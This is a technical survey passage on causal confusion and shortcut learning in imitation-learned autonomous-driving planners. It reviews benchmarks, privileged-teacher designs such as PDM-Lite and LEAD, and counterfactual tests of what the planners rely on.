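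Bansal and colleagues erased the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples. They report no student trained with the full trail throughout, so they explain the danger without measuring it. Their plain cloned student predicted recorded paths better than their final model, yet could not recover from any of 20 starts in which the car was off course. Erasing the trail does not explain this difference, because both models were trained that way. The final model drove better because its training also included artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

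### Stopping and never starting again

Codevilla and colleagues suspected that the student's speed input caused causal confusion. A student can hardly drive without this input, though it can manage without a trail of past positions. Their privileged teacher drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, slowed for pedestrians 5 to 15 metres away and stopped for nearer ones. They programmed it to react only to visible pedestrians, so it made limited use of its privileged information.

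NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark built to test the students, has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels (empty, regular and dense). Students drive the routes in the training town or a new one, in familiar or new weather. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a serious collision. The original CARLA benchmark counted any arrival as a success, even if the car had hit something on the way.

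Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed drive to the inertia problem if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained students on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, all from one town, and found that the share of these failures grew with more data. Their detailed results for empty streets compare 10 hours with 100, and the timeouts in those results include cars that stopped and never moved again.

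| Test conditions, empty streets | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

In the new town with new weather, the student trained on ten times as much data timed out on 42% of its drives, while the student trained on less data nearly always reached its destination. There were no other cars or pedestrians to wait for, and the student with more data didn't stop for most red lights either. It ran 78% of them, compared with 64% for the student with less data. In the training conditions, however, the extra data had cut red-light violations from 47% to 27%.

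Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the extra hours. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so longer recordings add repetition, including frames of a stationary car, faster than they add variety. This explanation seems incomplete, because the student trained on more data timed out less often in the new town with familiar weather. Perhaps the student falls back on its measured speed when the street looks too unfamiliar for it to interpret.

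The random seed used in training also matters. Codevilla and colleagues compared two students that had the same design and recordings but different seeds. One collided more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop where there was no danger. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues point to the same trade-off in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021): a student that uses more throttle stalls less but crashes more. They therefore compare students by the sum of the two failure rates. They also define inertia more strictly, as almost no speed for at least 15 seconds.

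To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues trained the student to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose the controls. The network can predict speed only by learning which speeds go with scenes such as an open road, a bend or a red light. The part of the network that chooses the controls can then use the visual features learned this way and depends less on the speed reading.

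In the new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% against 56%). Some students still stalled.

Codevilla and colleagues never trained a student without the speed reading, so they did not test the cue directly. They based their diagnosis on how the students failed and on the remedy's success, but both could have other explanations. A student that fails to recognise a green light in an unfamiliar town will also stay stopped, and predicting speed may help because it improves the network's perception. The diagnosis is still plausible, since a low speed alone gives the teacher no reason to stay stopped.

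### Planning from the speedometer

In experiments on recorded human driving, researchers have gone further and removed the camera input. They usually use nuScenes, a data set of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. A planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the average distance in metres between that path and the one the human driver took. A second score, also open-loop, counts how often the proposed path would have hit another road user. Researchers call the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate its "ego status".

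Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network with no camera or LiDAR input and added its inputs one at a time. With only the car's path over the last few frames, its average error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49, then speed reduced it to 0.35 and a navigation command to 0.29. The camera-based VAD had an error of 0.37. VAD had fewer predicted collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is two or three cases among 4,819.

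Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" and blame the test for its results. They also derived one of the model's inputs, the command, from the recorded car's future movement. Following common practice, they set it to "left" or "right" if the car moved more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds.

The path history was also a questionable input, because a human had driven the path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it and kept ego status and the command. They compared the resulting model, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, each tested with and without ego status. They also added a score for how often the proposed path crosses the edge of the road.

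| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

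UniAD and VAD, the two camera-based planners, had larger errors without ego status than a rule that just drives straight ahead. When they were given ego status, they did about as well as Ego-MLP, a network with no camera input. By the new score, Ego-MLP leaves the road slightly more often than either planner does with ego status.

Li and colleagues then fed blank images to the version of VAD that received ego status as an input. Its ability to detect objects dropped to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead multiplied the speed reading by 1.5 and left the images unchanged, the error rose to 3.20 metres.

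The second of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. Where a car will be in three seconds depends on its current speed, so any sound planner should propose a different path when given a different speed. The blank images are stronger evidence, because a planner that uses its cameras should do badly without them. But nearly three quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the cameras may add little.

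More varied scenes expose the shortcut. On nuScenes, the open-loop score made Zhai's camera-free network look better than it was. *DriveE2E*, a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, covers a broader range of driving behaviour. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that the network had the largest open-loop error of the five models tested and also drove worst, completing 1% of its drives successfully.

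Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, tested whether planners still depend on their speed reading on newer benchmarks. They used Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, which scores proposed paths in recorded traffic that doesn't react. Setting the speed reading to zero cut VAD's score from 81.2 to 51.5 on NAVSIM and its Driving Score from 44.35 to 14.63 on Bench2Drive. Halving the reading lowered the Driving Score only slightly, to 41.22. VAD was a weak driver to begin with, since the best students now exceed 90 on Bench2Drive.

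Tang and colleagues also designed a planner that makes one plan from the scene without ego status and another with it, then merges the two. It drove better than VAD, but setting the speed reading to zero still cut its Driving Score by 60%, compared with 67% for VAD. On nuScenes, the same change multiplied both planners' error by about nine. Tang and colleagues describe the reliance on ego status as much reduced, which seems to overstate the improvement.

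The issue also affects planners built on vision-language models. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports that two of these, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, predict paths much more accurately from ego status alone than from images alone. PixelPilot itself is more accurate from images, with an average error of 0.71 metres, compared with 0.90 metres from ego status. It plans in the camera image first, then converts the result to three dimensions.

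These recordings provide little evidence about privileged teachers, because a human driver doesn't have exact coordinates for every car nearby, though people may notice things that the cameras miss. The nuScenes results show that students learn to rely on speed even without a privileged teacher, but they can't show whether privilege makes this worse. An open-loop score also can't show that relying on speed leads to bad driving. Codevilla and his colleagues used a privileged teacher and had their students drive, but they had no less-informed teacher for comparison.

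### When the removed input is also a real cause

Experiments on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving, suggest that designers need not leave ego status out. Planners receive the positions of other road users directly and then drive in simulation. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) first tested ordinary cloning, where adding ego status did lower scores. The score of a transformer, a large type of network, fell from 61.25 to 54.76, and that of a simpler network fell from 54.90 to 53.64.

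They then trained the simpler network by letting it drive among replayed traffic and rewarding it for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. With this training, adding ego status raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. In the version of nuPlan where other cars react, the same planner scored 86.51, the best result among purely learned planners that imitate human drivers.

The input, the network and the human drivers were the same in both cases, so ego status must contain information that the planner needs. Yet with cloning, that information made the planner slightly worse. De Haan and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with Hopper, where access to the previous action made no significant difference to a student trained by a method that lets it act and compares its behaviour with the teacher's.

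Comparing a student's driving with and without a cue measures the cue's net effect. In the invented example with the hazard, the teacher's previous action misled the student, but remembering what it had seen itself would have helped. Past positions could contain both the misleading and the useful information, so removing them takes away both. If the student then drives better, the misleading information did more harm than the useful information did good. But the student may have been relying on the misleading information even if its driving doesn't improve.

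Overfitting is easier to check, as long as researchers report errors on unseen recordings alongside driving results, as de Haan and Wang did. Replacing the removed input with noise, as in de Haan's control, also keeps the network's size the same. But each version needs more than one training run. When Codevilla and colleagues trained one design twelve times with different seeds, its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%, more than most of the effects these comparisons are meant to detect.

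Another limitation of retraining is that it produces a different student. A network trained without a speed reading may learn to estimate speed from the images, so its driving reveals little about what the original network was using. To find that out, researchers have to leave the trained student unchanged and alter its inputs.

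## Tests that alter the scene in front of a trained planner

Changing one detail of a scene is hard when the planner uses cameras. To move a parked car by two metres, researchers have to redraw the street behind it in the camera images, and if the planner then drives badly, it may only have failed to recognise the redrawn car. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids both problems by using a student without cameras. The student receives a simple road map, the route, the speed limit and a list of nearby objects with their exact positions, sizes, orientations and speeds, so researchers can move a car by changing two numbers in that list.

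PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 recorded moments of PDM-Lite's driving. It outputs a path for steering and its predicted positions over the next two seconds, which set its speed. Because it receives the exact positions of surrounding objects, poor perception cannot explain its faults. Missing information explains few of them, since PlanT 2.0 receives most of what PDM-Lite reacts to. Fences are an exception, because PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive them as input. When oncoming cars cut into the lane on a bend, PDM-Lite allows for the fence on the other side of the lane, but PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hits it.

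The student scored well in November 2025. The Town13 rows use a normalised Driving Score, which penalises long routes less than the usual Driving Score.

| Routes | PlanT 2.0 | PDM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2, Driving Score | 74.7 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Bench2Drive, share of routes solved | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Town13, normalised score | 28.6 | 61.6 |
| Town13, with no training data from that town | 13.4 | 61.6 |

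The Longest6 v2 routes come from an older version of the CARLA competition and lack its newer situations, such as a construction site blocking the lane. Many of the student's failures on Bench2Drive happened in those situations. A student can therefore score slightly higher than its teacher on Longest6 v2 while relying on shortcuts that those routes don't expose.

### Shortcuts from a teacher with fixed habits

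A standard CARLA construction site has a warning sign with traffic cones behind it. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the whole site into the opposite lane, and PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around it, as if the site were in the car's lane. It also steered away from a site beside the road. When they removed the cones but left the sign in the lane, it planned to drive straight on.

The obstacles in the training scenes varied very little. The student's input included static objects only when they belonged to a construction site, because no others matter in CARLA's standard situations. The student could therefore fit the recordings by treating cones as a signal to swerve, without determining whether anything was in its way.

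PDM-Lite added its own regularity by changing lanes along much the same path every time. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car unusually close to an obstacle, the student had memorised the shape of the manoeuvre and could not make it steeper, so it planned the usual gentle lane change, which would have hit the obstacle.

In the next test, the car stood behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic made it unsafe to overtake. The researchers turned the car step by step towards the other lane. The student planned to wait at small angles, but at about 10 to 15 degrees its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenes tested, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

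PDM-Lite starts to pull out only when the road is clear, and the data set contains only successful runs, so every recorded car at an angle beside an obstacle went on to complete the manoeuvre. The angle reveals the teacher's earlier decision, much like the previous action printed on the Pong screen. A teacher that sometimes pulled out and then aborted would have supplied counterexamples, and so would recordings of failed overtaking. Training did include copies of scenes with the car slightly shifted and rotated, which weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

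In another CARLA situation, a parked car pulls out in front of the student. The student is trained to match where PDM-Lite's car went over the following two seconds. Just before the parked car moves, this target already includes PDM-Lite's braking in response. The student can't see that the car is about to move, but the arrangement of parked cars occurs only in this situation, so it learned to recognise the arrangement and brake early.

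Early braking then delays the parked car's departure, because CARLA times it by the student's speed. As a result, the student gets close to the car before it has moved. Gerstenecker and colleagues shifted the student towards the parked car to see what it would plan. As the gap shrank to 6 metres, the student correctly planned to go more and more slowly. Below 6 metres, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have collided. PDM-Lite's consistent approach had never produced such a late departure, so the recordings gave the student no example of waiting for one.

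After a crash, too, PlanT 2.0 often keeps accelerating, sometimes into further collisions, because its training recordings include no failed runs that show how to respond.

Spencer and colleagues' account of cloning fits these faults well. The student could have learned the right rule from its inputs, but the recordings did not cover the cases that separate that rule from the shortcut. The match between each fault and a gap in the data is persuasive, though Gerstenecker and colleagues did not train a second student on more varied driving to confirm it. (Nguyen and colleagues have since changed PDM-Lite itself.)

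### A student that cannot tell whether it has stopped

PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed as an input. In early trials, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that including it made the student drive worse overall, which they attributed to causal confusion.

Leaving it out caused a different problem. In the parked-car test, the student gets the same input whether it has stopped or is still rolling forward. Nothing in that input shows that the student stopped to let the other car out, so the student has no basis for continuing to wait.

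The student also appears to infer its speed from the speed limit. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as though the car were going faster and needed more room to stop. A car moving slowly on a road with a high limit could then brake less, or even accelerate, to match the stopping pattern it had learned. The student needs to know its speed, and removing a misleading input had left it to estimate that speed from a less reliable one.

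### Using geometry to find spurious objects

Gerstenecker and colleagues chose each alteration by hand. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for objects that a planner wrongly relies on. It requires no further training, whereas *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrains the planner to reduce such reliance.

CADET deletes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the plan moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the frame gives the object's influence $I$, between 0 and 1. A large influence could mean a shortcut or a sensible reaction to a pedestrian, so CADET also estimates whether the object could physically matter:

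$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ is how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's corridor, $\tau$ rises towards 1 as a collision becomes imminent, and $\omega$ is a weight for the type of object. The final score is

$$\text{score} = I\,(1-\rho)\,(1+\lambda\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ is its weight. That last factor needs repeated estimates for the same object and plays no part in the results below. CADET sets the score to zero if $\rho$ is at least 0.6, and flags an object as spurious if its score exceeds 0.5.

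To check the method against known answers, Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a planner with two deliberate shortcuts. It braked for mailboxes in all weather, and for billboards only in sunshine. Applying the formula to the average values for each type of object shows how it separates them:

| Object | Influence | Could it matter? ($\rho$) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
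| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (protected) |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The billboard's average is low because the planner ignored billboards outside sunny scenes.

CADET reached an F1 of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged objects that were spurious with the share of spurious objects that the method flagged. Influence alone reached 0.50, because it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. Geometry alone reached 0.31, because it flagged every tree. On a version of the planner with weaker shortcuts, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61.

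Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a camera-based planner trained on human driving, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Deleting an object rated relevant on geometric grounds changed the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting one rated irrelevant. Deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan about as much as deleting an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046 on their relative scale). They take this as a sign of occasional serious confusion. But a typical frame had about forty irrelevant objects, so this compares the largest of forty values with an average, and noise alone would push the largest value up.

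Deleting the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's open-loop error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude from this small change that open-loop error is a poor measure of causal reliance. The change could equally mean that the flagged objects hardly mattered to the plan, or that a few of them were useful. Guo and colleagues did not let the planner drive with those objects deleted, which might have settled the question.

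The method depends on geometry being able to identify what is spurious, and neither experiment tests whether it can. Guo and colleagues built their planner's shortcuts from roadside objects, which are irrelevant by the geometric criterion. The SparseDrive audit used $\rho$ itself to sort objects into the two groups, so the ratio of 9.5 shows only that the planner responds more to objects in or near its path.

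PlanT 2.0's faults are a harder test for CADET. CADET should flag cones in the opposite lane that cause a swerve, since they influence the student but are not in its path. It would protect cones in the student's own lane, even though the student uses them as a signal and drives into a sign there when the cones are missing. The car's angle and the speed limit are not objects, so CADET could not flag them.

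A geometric test can also flag a sensible reaction. A parked van beside the lane will not hit anyone, so its $\rho$ is close to zero, but a pedestrian may be standing behind it. A student that cannot see behind the van is right to slow down. The link between parked vans and hidden pedestrians stays the same whoever is driving, which is the condition that made a correlate safe to use in the invented hazard example. CADET would still flag the van if it had enough influence, and deleting the van would remove the caution.

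The formula also counts doubt about whether an object exists as evidence that the object cannot matter. Suppose the detector is only 30% sure that there is a car straight ahead. With a type weight of 1, $\rho$ can be no higher than 0.3. If the plan depends on that car more than on anything else, the score is at least 0.7, and CADET deletes the car.

### Edited photographs and planners that explain themselves

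In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs instead of object lists. They removed a pedestrian from each frame and filled in the background, then compared the plans that six released planners made with and without the pedestrian. Three of the six use vision-language models, which process images and text together. One comparison used 246 scenes from NAVSIM. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so Yang and colleagues also gave the planners a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second as input.

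In 787 combinations of planner, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Restoring the pedestrian changed the plan by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of them, or 1.9%. Five of the six planners had been trained on data that included this kind of scene, so unfamiliar images are a poor explanation for their results. The sixth, SimLingo, had learned to drive only in CARLA.

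On nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as making the image look like night. A careful driver may well slow down in the dark, so Yang and colleagues go too far in treating lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan. But three planners sped up in the darkened images, one by 37%, which is hard to defend.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) used nuPlan to compare the effect of images with that of speed and past movement. Its vision-language models learned from human driving, received the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal as text, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a plan. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered one model's closed-loop score over three seconds only from 92.4 to 92.3, so a planner can score well on this benchmark without relying much on vision.

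False text had far more effect. When Song and colleagues added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. When they mirrored the recorded path from left to right, the plan turned the other way, but the written reasoning still gave reasons for the original direction in every sample they inspected.

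A planner's explanation is weak evidence of what the planner relies on. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by removing the object that a planner had named as its reason. The new explanation no longer mentioned the object, so the text depended on the image, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. Even in unedited scenes, the planner Alpamayo-1.5 moved to the announced side in only 71 of 155 cases. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202, so the mismatch depends on the planner's design.

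Training a model to reason about causes does not necessarily make its decisions depend on them. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained models on accident videos to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. Compared with models trained without this step, they mostly became more cautious. Oh and Lee then hid parts of the picture. People changed their decisions mainly when the hidden part was the cause of the accident, but most of the models were no more sensitive to the cause than to anything else. One model trained with the explanation step changed 52% of its decisions when they hid the cause, 55% when they hid an irrelevant object, and 52% when they hid a patch of background.

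*CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks driving models counterfactual questions. One example asks whether the car could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it, and then asks for the path. Oh and Lee cite the benchmark's finding that accuracy on causal questions is uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting paths.

Most of these planners learned from human drivers or mixed sources, so the results are weak evidence about planners that learn from privileged teachers. They do show that planners with added language still rely on speed and past movement, as older planners did.

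### Unnatural scenes

A planner may react to the edit rather than to the missing object. Oh and Lee's models changed about half their decisions when only background was hidden, which suggests that the masking itself disturbed them. CADET deletes an object from SparseDrive by setting the object's internal features to zero, and the planner's training may never have included zeroed features.

Some researchers measure the side effects of editing. Yang and colleagues ran a separate detector on their edited photographs, and it still located the removed pedestrian in 8.5% of them. They also pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road, which moved the plans 5 to 17% as far as removing a pedestrian did. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the realism of three editing tools, chose the best, and discarded scenes with visible traces of editing, such as the red glow of a deleted car's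 tail lights.

An altered scene can have clean images and still be implausible. Yang and colleagues gave the model a speed of 8 metres per second alongside pictures from a stationary car, so the inputs contradicted each other. PlanT 2.0's object lists contain no visual artefacts, but some of the altered scenes would rarely occur unless the student had already made a mistake. For example, a car stands at 15 degrees in front of oncoming traffic only if it has begun to pull out at the wrong moment. Failing in that position is still a real fault, but the test does not measure how often the student would get into it.

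### From a changed plan to a crash

A planner revises its plan many times during a drive, so a bad plan in one frame may be corrected in the next or may lead to worse ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests which happens by making similar alterations in CARLA and letting the planners drive. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in Town13. The routes in each pair have the same road, traffic and destination, and differ in one deliberate change. The scores below are the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the percentage of routes driven successfully.

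| Driver | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact objects | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| PDM-Lite, extended | Exact state | 96.3 | 94.6 |

Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended PDM-Lite's rules to cover the new situations, so its score shows that the altered routes can be driven, but not that the teacher generalises better.

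The cones mattered as much on the road as in the still scenes. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with them and 0 without them. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead and fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. SimLingo fell from 76 to 56. Different students had evidently learned to rely on different parts of the same construction site. These figures come from a small sample. The 100 pairs cover 17 types of change, so there are about six pairs for each type and fewer for any one version of the construction site.

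Needless swerves lowered PlanT 2.0's score much less than failures to avoid obstacles. The model made a full evasive manoeuvre around a construction site outside its lane, and another around a mailbox on the centre line. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes for the construction site, but usually carried on. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 14% to 82.9 on routes where it should have ignored the change, and by 44% to 36.2 where it had to steer around an obstacle that looked different or was placed differently. In a still scene, a needless swerve and a failure to avoid an obstacle both count as wrong plans, but the failure is much more likely to end in a crash.

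Some failures on Fail2Drive have little to do with causal confusion. All four learned planners in the table fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. Standard CARLA data rarely includes a driver waiting at a fully blocked road, so the planners had little chance to learn to wait, whatever cues they used.

Fail2Drive does not include the test with the turned car. Nobody has yet measured how often PlanT 2.0 starts to pull out at the wrong moment and then continues into oncoming traffic because the car is already at an angle.

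## Experiments that change what the teacher sees and how it drives

Several of PlanT 2.0's faults come from the way PDM-Lite drives, so a different teacher might produce a better student. Changing the teacher also tests whether its privileged information harms the student. If two teachers differ only in the information they receive, and identical students are trained to imitate them, any difference between the students must come from that information.

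Grislain and colleagues ran this test in a maze of 13 by 13 squares before they turned to driving. The student had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but could see the goal only from close by. When the teacher's view was equally short, the student soon reached the best score possible for that view by cloning the teacher. The student stayed below that score when the teacher always knew where the goal was, because the demonstrations never showed the teacher searching.

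### Three mismatches between PDM-Lite and its student

In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues did something similar for driving in CARLA. They rewrote parts of the teacher, PDM-Lite, while keeping the student's design and the amount of data fixed. The new teacher and its recordings are also called LEAD, short for Learner-Expert Asymmetry in Driving.

Giving the teacher more privileged information had helped students in the past. In an early draft, Nguyen and colleagues recall that an older rule-based teacher and its students both drove better after the teacher's designers gave it the exact positions, speeds and future intentions of other road users. But by 2025 teachers were scoring close to the maximum on short routes, and students' scores had levelled off well below theirs.

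Nguyen and colleagues describe three mismatches. One, which they call visibility asymmetry, concerns hidden road users. PDM-Lite accounts for everything within 96 metres, including vehicles behind buildings, so it may stop for a fire engine that is not yet visible. The draft names such reactions as a source of causal confusion in the student.

Uncertainty asymmetry means that the teacher knows the scene more precisely than the student does. PDM-Lite knows the exact speed and acceleration of every car, so it can pass through small gaps and brake late without hitting anyone. A student that estimates speeds from images can't judge such gaps as well. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues show a student of PDM-Lite that brakes too late for a pedestrian in clear conditions because it copied a safety margin that is adequate only for a driver with exact measurements.

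Intent asymmetry is a difference in what the teacher and student know about the route. The teacher, PDM-Lite, follows a path with a point every 10 centimetres. The student gets a single target point, which can be 7.5 to 200 metres away, and has to infer the path the teacher will take to it.

### The new teacher

To address the first two mismatches, Nguyen and colleagues changed how the teacher chooses its speed and left its path planning alone. The details are in the paper and in a separate document by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*. The new teacher

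- ignores road users that the student's sensors would miss, which it checks by counting how many camera pixels show each one, with allowance for weather and darkness;
- reacts only to traffic lights in the camera's view, and stops further back from some overhead lights so that the lamp stays in the picture;
- drives no faster than nearby traffic suggests, even if the posted limit is higher, because the student sees speed signs only now and then;
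- stops for any moving pedestrian who is clearly visible, without first calculating whether their paths will cross;
- comes to a full stop for a visible emergency vehicle, where PDM-Lite often just slowed a little;
- treats other vehicles as twice their real length, width and height when it turns across traffic;
- slows down in rain, fog and darkness, between rows of parked cars, and before junctions with a blocked view.

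For blocked views, the teacher computes a score for each camera from the simulator's depth data:

$$s = \frac{q}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{|P_{\text{vis}}|}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the set of all valid points in the camera's view, and $P_{\text{vis}}$ contains those at a reasonable height and distance that belong to relevant object types. A high quantile of their distances, $q$, measures how far the view extends, and $d_{\max}$ scales it to at most 1. When the score is low, the view is poor and the teacher approaches the junction more slowly.

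LEAD is still a privileged teacher. It receives the exact position and size of every road user that passes the visibility check, and it still follows the dense route.

### The controlled comparison

The student in the main experiment was TransFuser++, which uses a front camera and LiDAR. Nguyen and colleagues, who call it TransFuser v5, trained it three times on PDM-Lite's recordings and three times on an equally large set of LEAD recordings from the same routes. All scores below are Driving Scores.

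| | PDM-Lite as teacher | LEAD as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student on Longest6 v2 | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 34.05 ± 1.50 |
| Student on Bench2Drive | 83.56 ± 0.32 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Teacher on Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Teacher on Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |

On Longest6 v2, the student's score rose by half even though the new teacher scored no higher than the old one. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the three training runs, the gains on both benchmarks are about four times their standard errors. Three runs is few, but the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

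In the draft's Longest6 v2 results, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.37 to 0.65 per kilometre, and red-light violations fell from 0.58 to 0.05. Route Completion also fell, from 71% to 63%, but it varied so much between runs that the drop may be noise. Under the older penalty rule used here, a student can score higher by completing less of the route. That cannot explain the whole improvement, because the violations fell per kilometre driven.

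The gain on Bench2Drive was much smaller, at 1.4 points. Its routes are about a tenth as long, so the same improvement per kilometre prevents fewer penalties on each route. Still, every route contains a dangerous situation, so a larger gain would have been reasonable to expect if reactions to hidden road users were the student's main problem there.

### Less privileged or more careful?

The new teacher has less information than PDM-Lite, but it also drives more cautiously, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Nguyen and colleagues lowered the top speed at urban junctions from 17.77 to 7.0 metres per second (64 to 25 km/h), raised the minimum distance to bicycles from 1 to 6 metres, and increased the time gap the teacher keeps when approaching a stop sign or red light from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

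They argue that the teacher did not become overly cautious, because the adjustments for poor visibility lower its target speed by at most 1.75 metres per second, almost always on streets with a 30 km/h limit. That figure can't include the new limit at junctions, which alone lowers the target speed by nearly 7 metres per second on a 50 km/h road.

Despite this difference in style, PDM-Lite and LEAD have the same Driving Score of 73 on Longest6 v2. PDM-Lite completes 100% of its routes there and LEAD 93%, so LEAD must lose fewer points to violations. On Bench2Drive, LEAD drives 96.6% of the routes without a violation, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite.

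A cautious teacher could help even a student with no causal confusion. The student's steering and timing are always slightly off, but if it copies a driver who leaves wide margins, it can make these small errors without hitting anything. The pedestrian example on the project page fits this explanation better than it fits causal confusion, because the conditions were clear and the student braked too late.

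A third possibility is that the student benefits from examples of the teacher's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the less-informed teacher sometimes misjudges a gap, as a student would, and then has to recover from a bad position. PDM-Lite's recordings seldom include such recoveries. PlanT 2.0 drove on into oncoming traffic partly because its training data had no examples of a manoeuvre going wrong, so these recordings could be valuable whatever caused the mistakes.

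The draft of *LEAD* attributes the whole gain to the checks on what the student's sensors can detect. The revised version, which appeared at a computer vision conference in June 2026, reports the same scores to two decimals but attributes the gain to all the changes. Neither version tests the sensor checks on their own.

The red-light result comes closest to linking one change in the teacher with one fault in the student. PDM-Lite sometimes stopped so near the line that an overhead lamp was out of the camera's view, so the student had to learn from other cues when to wait and when to go. LEAD stops where the lamp is visible, and its student ran more than 90% fewer red lights per kilometre. But LEAD also brakes harder and keeps a longer time gap on the approach, so the stopping position may not explain the whole drop.

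Testing two more teachers would have settled much of this. One would drive as carefully as LEAD but react to hidden road users, and the other would ignore hidden road users but keep PDM-Lite's margins. To learn which cues the students use, researchers would also have to alter a cue, such as the car's own speed, and check whether LEAD's student reacts less to the change than PDM-Lite's does.

Combining less knowledge with more caution still makes sense as a way to teach, though. In the invented hazard example, a teacher limited to the student's sensors missed hazards and passed those misses on to the student. LEAD's extra caution leaves a margin for such misses, so it helps with the imitation gap even though it makes the experiment harder to interpret.

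### Steering at the next route point

The third mismatch, over the route, leads to a shortcut known as target-point bias, in which the student steers towards the next route point even when the road or the traffic makes that the wrong choice. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, first described it in older CARLA students. They forced the car onto the pavement, a situation missing from the recordings. Two students that received the target point's coordinates, TransFuser and TCP, planned a path towards the point and so returned to their lane. A version of TransFuser that received only commands such as "turn left" got stuck on the pavement.

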